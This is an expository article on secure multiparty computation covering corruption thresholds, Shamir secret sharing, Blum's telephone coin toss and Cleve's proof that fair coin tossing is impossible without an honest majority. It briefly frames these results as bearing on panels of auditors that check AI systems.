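# Corruption thresholds and the impossibility of fairness in secure multiparty computation, and what they imply for panels of auditors

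## Parties, coalitions and the guarantees a threshold protects

Secure multiparty computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result from their private data without showing the data to one another or to a referee. A party is one participant, such as a person or a company's server. The subject grew out of attempts in the late 1970s and early 1980s to play poker and toss coins at a distance, and by the end of the 1980s cryptographers had shown how to compute any function this way. The guarantees the parties get depend on how many of them are secretly working together, and the most important thresholds are one third and one half of the group.

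The same question comes up for panels of auditors or AI companies that check an AI system together so that nobody has to trust any one of them. Some members may be captured, meaning they report what the audited company wants, so the panel's value depends on how many captured members it can have before it fails.

### A total without a referee

Suppose three firms lost 3, 8 and 9 million dollars to fraud last year. They want to know their combined losses, but none will show its figure to a rival. If all three completely trusted the same referee, each could privately tell the referee its figure, and the referee would announce the total of 20 million dollars and forget the rest. Cryptographers call this imaginary referee the ideal trusted party and measure real protocols against it. A protocol is secure if an attacker who cheats in it can achieve only what they could also have achieved against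 the trusted party.

That standard still allows some lying and some leakage. A firm can lie to the trusted party about its own losses, so a protocol can allow the same lie and still meet the standard. Any two of the three firms can also pool their figures and subtract them from the total of 20 to learn the third firm's, even if the trusted party is honest. Secure computation protects the computation itself, and the firms have to decide separately whether the result is safe to publish.

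Massachusetts uses secure multiparty computation to measure wage gaps from pay data that companies would rather not disclose. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to the university's server. The random numbers go to an independent third party, which adds them up across all companies and sends the sum to the server. The server subtracts that sum from the combined disguised totals to get the true total.

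To apply the same method to the three firms, we wrap the arithmetic around at 100, as a clock does at 12, so that a masked figure reveals nothing about the true one. The firms pick the random masks 61, 15 and 40. The server receives 64, 23 and 49, which add up to 136, or 36 after wrapping. The keeper of the masks adds them to get 116, or 16 after wrapping, and sends 16 to the server. The server computes 36 − 16 = 20 and publishes the result.

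### Four guarantees

This little scheme can go wrong in several distinct ways.

Privacy means that no party learns more than the result and what it can infer from the result and its own data. If the server and the keeper secretly share what they hold, they can subtract 61 from 64 to get the first firm's losses, then do the same for the other firms. This breaks privacy, but every firm still receives the right total on time.

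Correctness means that the result the honest parties receive is the right one. Suppose the keeper throws the masks away and sends the server an invented sum, 50. The server computes 36 − 50, which is 86 on the clock, and every firm receives 86, which is wrong. No firm's figure has leaked, but nobody, not even the keeper, knows the true total.

In this field, fairness means only that if any party learns the result, every honest party learns it too. A server that computes 20 and then publishes nothing breaks fairness, even though it has not revealed any firm's losses or told anyone anything false.

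Guaranteed output delivery means that the honest parties obtain the result whatever the corrupted ones do. This guarantee fails if the keeper refuses to send its sum, but fairness survives because the server and the keeper know no more about the total than the firms do. Cohen and Lindell (2016), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, give a simpler example, which adds a roll call to the start of any protocol that guarantees delivery. Every party must announce "OK", and if one stays silent, everybody stops. Any party can then prevent the computation, but only before anyone has learned anything.

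The two properties are easy to confuse because delivery implies fairness. The silent server above broke both. With only two parties, fairness also implies delivery, since if one party leaves, the honest party can substitute a default value for the missing input and compute the result alone. Cohen and Lindell point out that with three or more parties, the honest ones may not know whose data to replace, and replacing an honest party's data could be disastrous in something like an election.

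A protocol has full security when all four guarantees hold. Many practical protocols provide only security with abort, which preserves privacy and correctness but lets the adversary see the result and then keep the other parties from receiving it.

### Coalitions and thresholds

Cryptographers usually assume that a single adversary directs all the cheating. It controls a set of corrupted parties, called a coalition, sees everything they see and, in the worst case, decides every message they send. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since real cheats may not know about each other, but it means the designer doesn't have to guess which of them are working together.

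Cohen and Lindell distinguish three degrees of misbehaviour, all of which appear in the fraud example. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but pool what they see, as the server and the keeper did. Fail-stop parties may also quit early, like the server when it went silent. Malicious parties may do anything, including inventing a sum.

A protocol has n parties, of which t are corrupted. The corruption threshold is the largest t under which a given guarantee still holds, so one protocol can have different thresholds for different guarantees. If we count only the two organisations that do the computing in the masking scheme, the threshold for privacy is 1, because neither can read a firm's figure alone. The thresholds for correctness and delivery are both 0, because either organisation alone can make the total wrong or hold it up.

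NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the US standards agency, warns that an attacker who corrupts one piece of a divided key may learn nothing about the key and still ruin the output. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) turns this warning into a rule. It requires submitters to say which threshold applies to each main security property, and asks them to explain what breaks if the assumptions fail. It accepts security with abort where availability is not critical.

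Adding parties does not by itself raise a threshold. Boston University explains the idea behind the wage project with an example of ten people in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first person adds a secret random number to their salary and passes the sum on, each of the others adds their own salary, and at the end the first person subtracts the random number. If the fourth and sixth people collude, they can work out the fifth person's salary by subtracting the number the fifth person received from the number they passed on. The privacy threshold is therefore 1 when n is 10, and it would still be 1 in a circle of a thousand.

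When fewer than half of the parties are corrupted (t < n/2), the protocol has an honest majority. Cryptographers call every other case a dishonest majority, including a two-party protocol with one corrupted party.

A broadcast channel also affects what the honest parties can achieve. It ensures that every party receives the same message, though the message may be false. Without one, a corrupted server could tell one firm "20" and another "86" over separate private lines. If those two firms complain, the third cannot tell whether the server sent two different numbers or one of the firms is misreporting. Cohen and Lindell prove that, with a broadcast channel, any function the parties can compute fairly can also be computed with guaranteed delivery. Roughly, the honest parties can work out who caused a stoppage and carry on without that party.

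### Shamir's secret sharing

The masking scheme stops working if either organisation drops out. The standard fix is to divide a secret so that some of the pieces are enough to recover it. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With physical locks, they need 462 of them, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

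Shamir replaced the locks with a little algebra. In k-of-n secret sharing, any k of the n holders can rebuild the secret, and fewer than k learn nothing about it. When k = 2, the scheme needs only a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. The secret is the height at x = 0, where nobody holds a point. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the secret. The first and second see the line rise from 10 to 13 in one step, so one step earlier its height was 7. The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and also get 7.

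One holder alone has a single point, and lines of every slope pass through it. With ordinary whole numbers, though, a share can still reveal something about the secret. The second holder's 13 is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be odd. Shamir's scheme prevents this by keeping only remainders after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and n. With the prime 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. The second holder now knows only that the secret plus twice the slope leaves a remainder of 2, and for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one of the eleven possible slopes fits. For example, secret 0 goes with slope 1, secret 1 with slope 6, and secret 7 with slope 3. Since every slope was equally likely, the holder has learned nothing about the secret.

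For larger k, the line becomes a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Any k points determine the polynomial, while k − 1 points leave exactly one possible polynomial for each candidate secret.

Shares of this kind can also be added together, which makes them useful for computing as well as for storage. Suppose three servers replace the server and the keeper, and each firm splits its figure into shares using its own line, this time with the prime 101. If the slopes are 5, 2 and 4, the first server receives 8, 10 and 13, which add up to 31. The second server's shares add up to 42 and the third's to 53. These sums lie on the line 20 + 11x, so any two servers can recover the total of 20 even if the third goes offline, and no server alone learns anything about any firm's figure.

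A server that reports a false sum is harder to deal with. The three sums no longer lie on a line, so the firms know that something is wrong but not which server is responsible. Verifiable secret sharing, which Benny Chor and colleagues introduced in 1985, lets holders check shares and throw out the false ones.

### Who can read and who can block

Once the honest holders can recognise false shares, a coalition can attack only by pooling its shares to read the secret early or by withholding them so that nobody can recover it.

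Reading takes k colluders. Blocking works when the remaining n − t holders are too few, that is, when n − t < k, which is the same as t ≥ n − k + 1. So secrecy survives up to k − 1 corrupted holders and recovery survives up to n − k. The two thresholds always add up to n − 1, and whatever a designer gains on one is lost on the other. For nine holders:

| k | Colluders needed to read | Colluders needed to block | Threshold for secrecy | Threshold for recovery |
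|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for protecting keys. This is the middle row, where both thresholds are just under half. He also recognised that other settings are useful, since k determines how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to block it. The masking scheme is the case k = n = 2, so reading requires both organisations and either one can block it.

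A phrase like "three out of five" is ambiguous unless the speaker says what the three refers to. NIST uses separate notations for the number of compromised components a system can tolerate and the number of sound components it needs.

The table treats reading and blocking as equally bad, but blocking is easier to detect. *Good things come to those who wait*, by Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, discusses groups of computers that jointly publish random numbers. In some designs, each member secret-shares its random contribution among the others. Any k colluders can then read the honest members' contributions early and adjust their own to suit, while n − k + 1 colluders can withhold shares and force a restart. According to a footnote, early reading leaves no public evidence, but honest members notice a restart and can identify who caused it.

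Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Public Tracing* that classical secret sharing has no mechanism for holding parties accountable if they sell their shares, even when they are too few to rebuild the secret. Cryptographers have been trying to add such a mechanism since 2021.

Bonneau and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two attacks may justify a k other than one half of n. With nine holders and k = 8, two holders can block recovery, but the other seven will see this and can replace them. With k = 3, three holders can read everything for years without anyone else ever finding out. A high k seems better where a delay does less harm than an unnoticed leak, though recovery then requires almost every holder to take part.

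## 1981–1986: tossing a coin by telephone, and Cleve's proof that it cannot be fair

In a group of two, a single cheat is half the group, so an honest majority is impossible once either member cheats. One of the first problems cryptographers tried to solve in this setting involves no private data. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Alice tosses the coin and tells Bob he has lost, he has no reason to believe her.

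A good protocol would give heads and tails a probability of one half each, even if one of the two parties cheats. The bias is the distance between a result's probability and one half, so a cheat who can make heads come up 75% of the time achieves a bias of 1/4.

### Sealing a number

Blum's idea was to make Alice fix a secret before Bob makes a guess about it.

1. Alice picks a random whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
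2. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even.
3. Alice sends x. Bob computes f(x) himself, checks that it matches what she sent before, and wins if his guess was right.

Here f(x) is a commitment, a sealed value that its sender can open later but cannot change. It must give Bob no hint about whether x is odd or even, and Alice must not be able to find an odd and an even number with the same f(x), or she could reveal whichever one made his guess wrong. Blum warned that a function with the first property might be hard to find or might not exist, so he based the actual protocol on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

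This example of the protocol uses numbers far too small to be safe. Bob multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 7, and sends Alice the product, 21. Alice picks 5, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by 21, which is 4. The numbers below 21 whose squares leave the remainder 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. Each has a label that is quick to calculate, called the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 for 5 and 16 and −1 for 2 and 19. Bob knows the primes, so he can find all four numbers, but he can't tell which one Alice picked. He guesses the label of her number, and Alice then reveals the number.

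If he correctly guesses +1, Alice would want to claim that she had picked 2. But if she knew both 2 and 5, their difference, 3, would give her one of Bob's primes. In general, anyone who can find two numbers with the same square and different labels can factor Bob's product. Blum used primes of 80 digits, and estimated that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor their product in five years. Preventing Alice from changing her number therefore depends on factoring being hard, but Bob's inability to know the label before he guesses doesn't depend on any assumption.

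Bob could still cheat by choosing a product for which all the numbers with the same square share a label, because he could then always work out the right answer. To show that he hasn't done this, he first sends Alice 80 squares, and for each one she asks for a number with that square and a label she picks at random. A bad product has only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing this test.

### The party who opens last

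Alice knows who has won as soon as she hears Bob's guess, but Bob doesn't know until she sends x. Blum wanted this delay because it lets Bob force Alice to use random secret numbers in a larger protocol, such as a card game, without seeing them himself.

It also lets her cheat. She sends x if she has won and hangs up if she has lost, which leaves Bob to decide the result by tossing his own coin. She wins half the time outright and half of the remaining times on Bob's coin, so her overall probability of winning is 3/4.

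If Alice disappears, Bob needs to toss a fresh coin. Suppose each of them contributes a random bit, and the result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If Bob used his own bit whenever Alice disappeared, she could seal a 1 and wait for his bit. Opening her seal would give the opposite of his bit and hanging up would give the bit itself, so she could always get the result she wanted.

Treating a party who hangs up as the loser works for the car, where everybody knows which result Alice wants. It works less well when the coin decides something less personal, such as which computer in a network goes first, because a cheat who prefers the penalty result can get it every time by quitting. The rule also punishes people whose phone line fails.

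Blum acknowledged this problem in a footnote: if Alice dislikes the result, she can claim that Bob never sent his guess, and if Bob dislikes it, he can claim that Alice never sent x. He proposed that both sign their messages and that a judge, who could be a computer program, make them finish the protocol. This brings back a referee, though only for disputes. Without the judge, the protocol provides only security with abort, as Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*. They consider a stricter requirement, under which the honest party must announce a bit even after catching the other cheating.

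The attack also works in larger groups where everyone seals a random number, then opens it, and the numbers are combined to give the result. Bonneau and colleagues call it the last-revealer attack, because the cheater waits until everyone else has opened their numbers before deciding whether to drop out.

### The majority of many coins

The first repair was to toss many coins and take the majority, so that spoiling one coin would rarely change the outcome. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) describes a two-party version and credits the version for larger groups to a 1985 manuscript by Baruch Awerbuch, Manuel Blum and colleagues. The manuscript never appeared in print, but according to *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2022), its protocol remained the best known for more than two decades.

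With two parties, Alice first seals r random bits, where r is odd, and sends them all to Bob. For each coin, Bob then sends a random bit and Alice opens her next one. The coin is heads if the two bits match and tails otherwise. If Alice refuses to open a bit, Bob replaces it and all her later bits with random bits of his own. The majority of the r coins decides the result.

If Alice wants heads, her best plan is to quit the first time a coin lands tails. The later coins are equally random whether she stays or quits, so quitting only replaces that tails with a fresh coin, which lands heads half the time. The replacement can change the majority only if heads would otherwise have lost by one coin, so her bias is half the probability of that outcome. No other timing can do better, because she can never replace more than one coin.

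With one coin, that probability is 1/2 and the bias is 1/4, as before. With three coins, the probability is 3/8 and the bias is 3/16. For larger r, the likely numbers of heads span about √r values, and each value near the middle has a probability of about 0.8/√r. The bias is about 0.4/√r, so Alice and Bob need four times as many coins to halve it. Bob has no such attack, because Alice learns how each coin landed no later than he does.

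In a larger group, every party seals and opens a bit for each coin. Buchbinder and colleagues give the bias for n parties as order n/√r, since each member of a coalition can quit at a different moment.

Cleve thought this was good enough for many applications. But cryptographers usually want a cheater's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed inverse power of the honest parties' effort, and a bias of 1/√r shrinks much more slowly than that.

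### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Quitting can do more damage when the parties have private data. In *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation*, Pinkas gives the example of a sale between Eve, who has a secret minimum price, and Charlie, who makes a secret offer. If the offer is high enough, the protocol announces the midpoint as the price. Suppose Eve's minimum is 60 and Charlie offers 100, so the price is 80. If Eve sees the result first, she can work out Charlie's offer, pretend the connection has failed, and run the protocol again with a minimum of 100 to sell for 100.

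Cryptographers in the 1980s tried to prevent this with gradual release. The two parties exchange sealed results and then take turns giving each other hints that make the seals easier to break. In the scheme Pinkas describes, breaking a seal by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ steps at first, and each hint halves the remaining work. Whoever quits is only one hint ahead, so the other party can still open its result with about twice as much work as the quitter needs.

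The older schemes released the bits of the secret or its key directly, which favours whoever has more computers. With 50 bits still hidden, one machine that tries a billion combinations a second needs up to 13 days, while a thousand such machines need up to 19 minutes. Boneh and Naor, in *Timed Commitments*, note this weakness in all the earlier schemes and design seals that extra machines don't help to break. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, still class gradual release as only partial fairness. Releasing the secret in smaller pieces reduces each party's lead, but one party is still ahead after every message.

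### Default outputs

Cleve proved that some lead of this kind exists in every coin-tossing protocol and that a cheat can use it to bias the coin. His proof covers any protocol with r rounds, in each of which Alice sends a message and then Bob sends one. At the end, each announces a bit. If both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, for some ε > 0. This is a weak requirement, since two people who toss separate coins without talking agree half the time.

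**Theorem.** In any such protocol, Alice or Bob can bias the other's announced bit by at least ε/(4r + 1), just by choosing when to quit.

A party quits by sending only zeros from some round onwards. The honest party still has to announce a bit. That bit is its default output for that round, and the whole proof is about these default outputs.

Let aᵢ be the bit that Alice announces if Bob quits at round i, so that his last real message to her was in round i − 1. Let bᵢ be the bit that Bob announces if Alice's last real message was in round i. The bits aᵣ₊₁ and bᵣ are the ones they announce when nobody quits. In the order in which Alice and Bob can compute them, the default outputs form a chain that switches back and forth between the two:

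b₀, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aᵣ, bᵣ, aᵣ₊₁

At the start of the chain, b₀ and a₁ are independent, because Alice and Bob can each compute their value before they exchange any messages. At the end, bᵣ and aᵣ₊₁ agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. The probability that consecutive values agree must therefore rise somewhere along the chain, and wherever it rises, either Alice or Bob can bias the coin by quitting.

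### The 4r + 1 ways to quit

Suppose Alice wants Bob to announce 0. She picks a round i, behaves honestly until then, and computes aᵢ before sending her message for that round. If aᵢ is 0, she sends the message and quits in the next round, so Bob announces bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, she quits at once and Bob announces bᵢ₋₁. She hopes that sending the message will make Bob's default output more likely to match aᵢ, so she sends it only when aᵢ is 0.

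| Cheat | Looks at | If it is the wanted bit | If it is the other bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, at round i | aᵢ | sends one more message, so Bob announces bᵢ | quits at once, so Bob announces bᵢ₋₁ |
| Bob, at round i | bᵢ | sends one more message, so Alice announces aᵢ₊₁ | quits at once, so Alice announces aᵢ |

Either Alice or Bob can cheat, in any of the r rounds, and aim for either 0 or 1, which makes 4r strategies. In the remaining strategy, Alice never sends anything and Bob announces b₀.

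### Adding up the biases

Write P for probability. When Alice uses round i to push for 0, Bob announces 0 either because aᵢ and bᵢ are both 0 or because aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ₋₁ is 0. Her bias is

P(aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0) + P(aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ₋₁ = 0) − 1/2.

When she pushes for 1 at the same round, it is

P(aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1) + P(aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ₋₁ = 1) − 1/2.

Now add the two. The first terms cover all the ways in which aᵢ and bᵢ can agree, and the second terms cover all the ways in which aᵢ and bᵢ₋₁ can differ. The sum is P(aᵢ = bᵢ) + P(aᵢ ≠ bᵢ₋₁) − 1, which is the same as

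P(aᵢ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁).

So Alice's two biases at round i add up to exactly the rise in agreement over one step of the chain. By the same calculation, Bob's two biases at round i add up to the rise over the next step:

P(aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ).

When all 4r biases are added together, each probability in the middle of the chain appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. Only the two ends are left:

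P(aᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ) − P(a₁ = b₀).

The first of these is at least 1/2 + ε. For the second, let p be the probability of b₀'s more likely value, so p is at least 1/2. Since a₁ is independent of b₀, the two match with probability at most p. The 4r biases therefore add up to at least 1/2 + ε − p.

This could be zero or less if Bob's first default output were lopsided, but then Alice could exploit it by never sending anything, which gives a bias of p − 1/2. Including that strategy brings the total bias of all 4r + 1 strategies to at least ε. Their average is therefore at least ε/(4r + 1), and the best strategy does at least that well, which completes the proof.

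### The theorem applied to real protocols

Blum's protocol has two rounds. In the first, Alice sends her seal and Bob sends his guess. In the second, Alice opens the seal and Bob sends nothing. If either quits before the honest party can tell who has won, the honest party tosses a coin.

The defaults b₀, a₁ and b₁ are then unrelated coin tosses, and each agrees with its neighbour half the time. Once Alice hears Bob's guess, she knows the true result, so a₂ equals it, while b₁ is still a coin toss. When she opens the seal, b₂ becomes the true result as well. Her move raises the agreement from 1/2 to 1, so her two biases at round 2 must add up to 1/2. Each is 1/4, as in the earlier attack, where she gets the result she wants three times out of four.

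The protocol has nine quitting strategies, and the other seven gain nothing. The average gain across all nine is 1/18, the amount the theorem guarantees when Alice and Bob always agree, and the best strategy gains more than four times that. The theorem guarantees only that some strategy works, not that each party can cheat or that a cheat can push the coin in either direction. But because the protocol is public, a would-be cheat can simulate both roles on a computer many times beforehand and measure which strategies work.

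If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound becomes 1/(8r + 2). With 10 rounds, some cheat can achieve a bias of at least 1/82, or 1.2 percentage points. With 100 rounds, the figure is 1/802, or about an eighth of a percentage point. The majority protocol does much worse than this. It takes one round more than it has coins, so 9 coins take 10 rounds:

| Rounds | Cheat's best chance of the wanted result, majority protocol | Least that some cheat can achieve in any protocol |
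|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.3% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50.12% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 50.01% |

Cleve left the gap between the two columns as an open problem. More than twenty years later, Moran and colleagues found a two-party protocol with a bias of order 1/r.

A coin that comes up heads 50.01% of the time is fair enough for everyday purposes, but the theorem implies that much smaller biases are impractical to reach. Halving the bias takes at least twice as many rounds, whereas adding a single bit to an encryption key doubles the work of breaking it by brute force. To get the bias down to 2⁻⁸⁰, Alice and Bob would need about 2⁷⁷ rounds, which would take nearly five billion years at a million rounds per second.

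### From two parties to n

Cleve extended the result to larger groups by dividing them in two. In any coin-tossing protocol for n parties, Alice can run the programs of half the parties on her computer while Bob runs the rest on his, with the halves as equal as possible if n is odd. Messages within a half stay on one computer, and messages between the halves go over the phone. This is a two-party coin toss, so one of the 4r + 1 strategies works against it. A coalition that controls all the parties in the cheater's half can use the same strategy in the original protocol.

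The conversion takes more rounds because the parties speak one after another on several channels. With c channels, the guaranteed bias falls to ε/(4rnc + 1). If four parties share a single channel and always agree after 100 rounds, they are exposed to a bias of at least 1/3,202.

When n is even, corrupting exactly half of the parties is enough to bias the coin, so two corrupted parties out of four can do so. The parties may talk in private or in public, and the coalition cannot read private messages between honest parties. Its members need a private channel among themselves to coordinate their actions. Cleve also left open how much bias corrupted parties could cause without such a channel.

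### Why an honest majority escapes

An honest majority can toss a fair coin, given a broadcast channel. The proof doesn't rule this out, even though nothing in it seems to depend on the two sides being equal in size. The reason is which side gets to carry out the attack.

Suppose two of five parties are corrupted, and let Alice stand for those two and Bob for the honest three. All five seal random bits and share them using the verifiable version of Shamir's scheme, which exposes false shares and lets any three parties rebuild the bits. Once the sharing is finished, the honest three can rebuild the result without help, so Bob's default output is already the final result. The corrupted pair hold only two shares of each honest party's bit, from which they can learn nothing about the bit, so Alice's default output is still a blind guess.

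Agreement between the two sides jumps when the three send out their shares. That step in the chain belongs to Bob, and only the three could profit from it, by reading the result and then withholding their shares. So the theorem holds for this protocol, but the attack it guarantees requires corrupting three of the five parties. If the pair quit, the other three still get the same result.

*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) describes the same workaround for any computation. The parties first run a protocol with security with abort that gives them only shares of the result, and half of the parties, rounded up, can rebuild the result from their shares. A corrupted minority that stops this stage has too few shares to learn anything. If the protocol also identifies a culprit each time it is stopped, the others can expel that party and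 start again, and they succeed after at most t + 1 attempts. Once the parties have their shares, the minority cannot prevent the rest from combining them.

This use of secret sharing fails when two of four parties are corrupted, because the thresholds for secrecy and recovery add up to only 3 and can't both be 2. Cleve's theorem rules out every other method too, at least for parties who start with nothing in common and take turns to speak.

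### What the attacker needs, and what the proof takes for granted

The attacker only has to run the honest program, look once at its own default output and be able to stop sending messages. It is a fail-stop party that never lies, and it doesn't try to break anyone's encryption. Moran and colleagues stress that the bound therefore holds whatever computational problems turn out to be hard. Cryptographers can usually get around an obstacle by assuming that some new problem is infeasible to solve, but such an assumption doesn't help here because the attack doesn't depend on solving a hard problem.

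Detecting the cheating doesn't solve the problem either. Bob can see that Alice has stopped responding, but he still has to announce a result, and Alice knows in advance what rule he will follow because it is part of the protocol. He also can't be sure that she is cheating, since an honest person with a bad connection would look the same to him.

The proof rests on three conditions. First, the honest party must announce a bit. Without that requirement, Blum's protocol would be good enough. Second, Alice and Bob must not share secret random bits at the start, or b₀ and a₁ would not be independent. Third, one party must speak second in each round. Two people in the same room can avoid this by holding up fingers at the same moment and checking whether the total is odd or even, but on the telephone one of them can always wait to hear the other.

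Bonneau and colleagues point out another premise that Cleve did not spell out, which is that the attacker must know its default output before its next message is due. Cleve's model guarantees this, because an honest party must be able to compute its default output in a reasonable amount of time, so a cheat can too, and the model has no clock that could run out while the cheat is still working. In practice, an honest party may be able to spend an hour computing the result after the last message, while a cheat has perhaps a few seconds between messages. If the default output takes longer than that to compute, the cheat has to decide whether to quit before it knows that output. Protocols that use deliberately slow functions rely on this.

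### Other functions that fall with the coin

The theorem also rules out fair protocols for some functions that involve private data. The simplest is exclusive or (XOR), which takes one bit from each party and outputs 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

If Alice and Bob had a fair protocol for XOR, they could toss a coin by each entering a random bit. As long as Alice's bit is random and Bob knows nothing about it when he chooses his own, the result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever he enters. If he quits before learning the result, Alice uses 0 as his bit and announces her own bit as the result, which is just as random. Because the protocol is fair, he cannot learn the result and then keep it from her. The coin would therefore be unbiased, which Cleve proved to be impossible, so no fair protocol for XOR can exist under the same conditions.

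In its general form, this argument shows that no two-party protocol can fairly compute a function that would let the parties toss a fair coin. *Full Characterization of Functions that Imply Fair Coin Tossing* (Asharov, Lindell and Rabin, 2013) starts from this result. For about two decades, most cryptographers went further and believed that no function of any interest could be computed fairly without an honest majority. Gordon and colleagues, who describe this belief as accepted folklore, showed in 2008 that it was wrong.

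## 1987–1989: what can be guaranteed below one third, below one half and above

Cleve's theorem limits what a group can do once half of its members may be corrupted. Over the next three years, cryptographers showed that parties with an honest majority and a broadcast channel can compute any function with full security. Without the channel, fewer than one third of the parties may be corrupted. The one-third limit comes from an older problem about faulty computers that did not involve secrecy.

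### Three parties and one liar

Engineers often make a computer more reliable by running several processors and taking a majority vote on their outputs. The vote helps only if the working processors all start from the same data, but a faulty clock or sensor can send them different readings. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that a group needs four processors to cope with one that is faulty. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough.

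Two years later, the same three researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold the problem as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. One of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

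Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the second says he heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first must attack. The first lieutenant hears the same words in both cases, so he must also attack when the commander is the liar. But in that case the second lieutenant heard "retreat" and, by the same reasoning, must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

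Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like this one, since equally plausible ones have "proved" false results. The 1980 paper gives the rigorous proof and shows that even unlimited further messages would not help, because the traitor can keep up both stories. The result extends to larger groups in the same way as Cleve's. Three people can each run the programs of about a third of the parties, so a protocol that let 3t parties cope with t traitors would also let three parties cope with one.

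Letting the lieutenants toss coins doesn't guarantee agreement either. Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, allowed all three to act at random and asked how often they could succeed against the worst possible traitor. The best they can do is (√5 − 1)/2, about 62% of the time, if the traitor can wait to hear the others' messages in each round, and two thirds if everybody has to speak at once.

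With four parties and one traitor, a simple vote works. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports received. If a lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct reports. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Tolerating t traitors takes at least 3t + 1 parties and t + 1 rounds of messages.

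Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants will find out when they compare letters. In larger groups, each lieutenant adds a signature before passing an order on. An order with t + 1 signatures must have gone through at least one loyal person, who will have shown it to everyone else. Signatures therefore give the parties a broadcast channel however many of them are corrupted. However, the parties must know one another's genuine signatures beforehand, and digital signatures are only as secure as the mathematical problem behind them.

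### Proving that every message is honest

Agreeing on a message is a much simpler task than computing a function of private data. In *How to Play Any Mental Game*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) proved the first completeness theorem for groups, which covers every function instead of a single task such as poker or voting. Their proof assumes the existence of trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Blum's squares are an example, since anyone can square a number but only Bob, who knew the two primes, could find the square roots.

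They start with a protocol for semi-honest parties, which keeps the data private however many of them pool what they see. It relies on oblivious transfer, in which Alice offers Bob two messages and he reads one without her finding out which. If Alice holds a bit *a* and offers the messages 0 and *a*, Bob can use his own bit to choose between them. He gets 0 if his bit is 0 and *a* if it is 1, which is the product of the two bits.

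Alice picks a trapdoor function and keeps the key that reverses it. Bob sends her two numbers that look equally random to her. He made one by running the function on an input he chose, so he knows how to reverse that one. Alice reverses both numbers and masks one message with a bit from the first result and the other message with a bit from the second. Bob can remove only one of the masks. A malicious Bob could make both numbers by running the function on inputs he chose and then read both messages, so the protocol as it stands is safe only against parties who follow the rules.

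Goldreich and colleagues dealt with malicious parties by making every party prove that it is following the rules. At the start, each party shares its input and its random numbers among the group so that any majority can rebuild them and no minority can learn anything about them. It then sends every message with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the others that an honest party would have sent the same message and reveals nothing else. A party can still go silent, but the majority will then rebuild its input and carry on in its place.

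This gives full security for any function when fewer than half of the parties are corrupted. The security is computational, so it would fail against an adversary able to reverse the trapdoor function.

### Adding and multiplying shares

A year later, two teams independently dropped the assumption that some problem is hard to compute. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård (1988), in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, assumed only that every pair of parties has a private channel. Chaum and colleagues suggest that the parties could hand each other notes on paper. This security is unconditional, meaning it holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

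Both teams compute directly on Shamir's shares. Any function a computer can compute breaks down into additions and multiplications, so they only need to show how to add and multiply numbers without revealing them.

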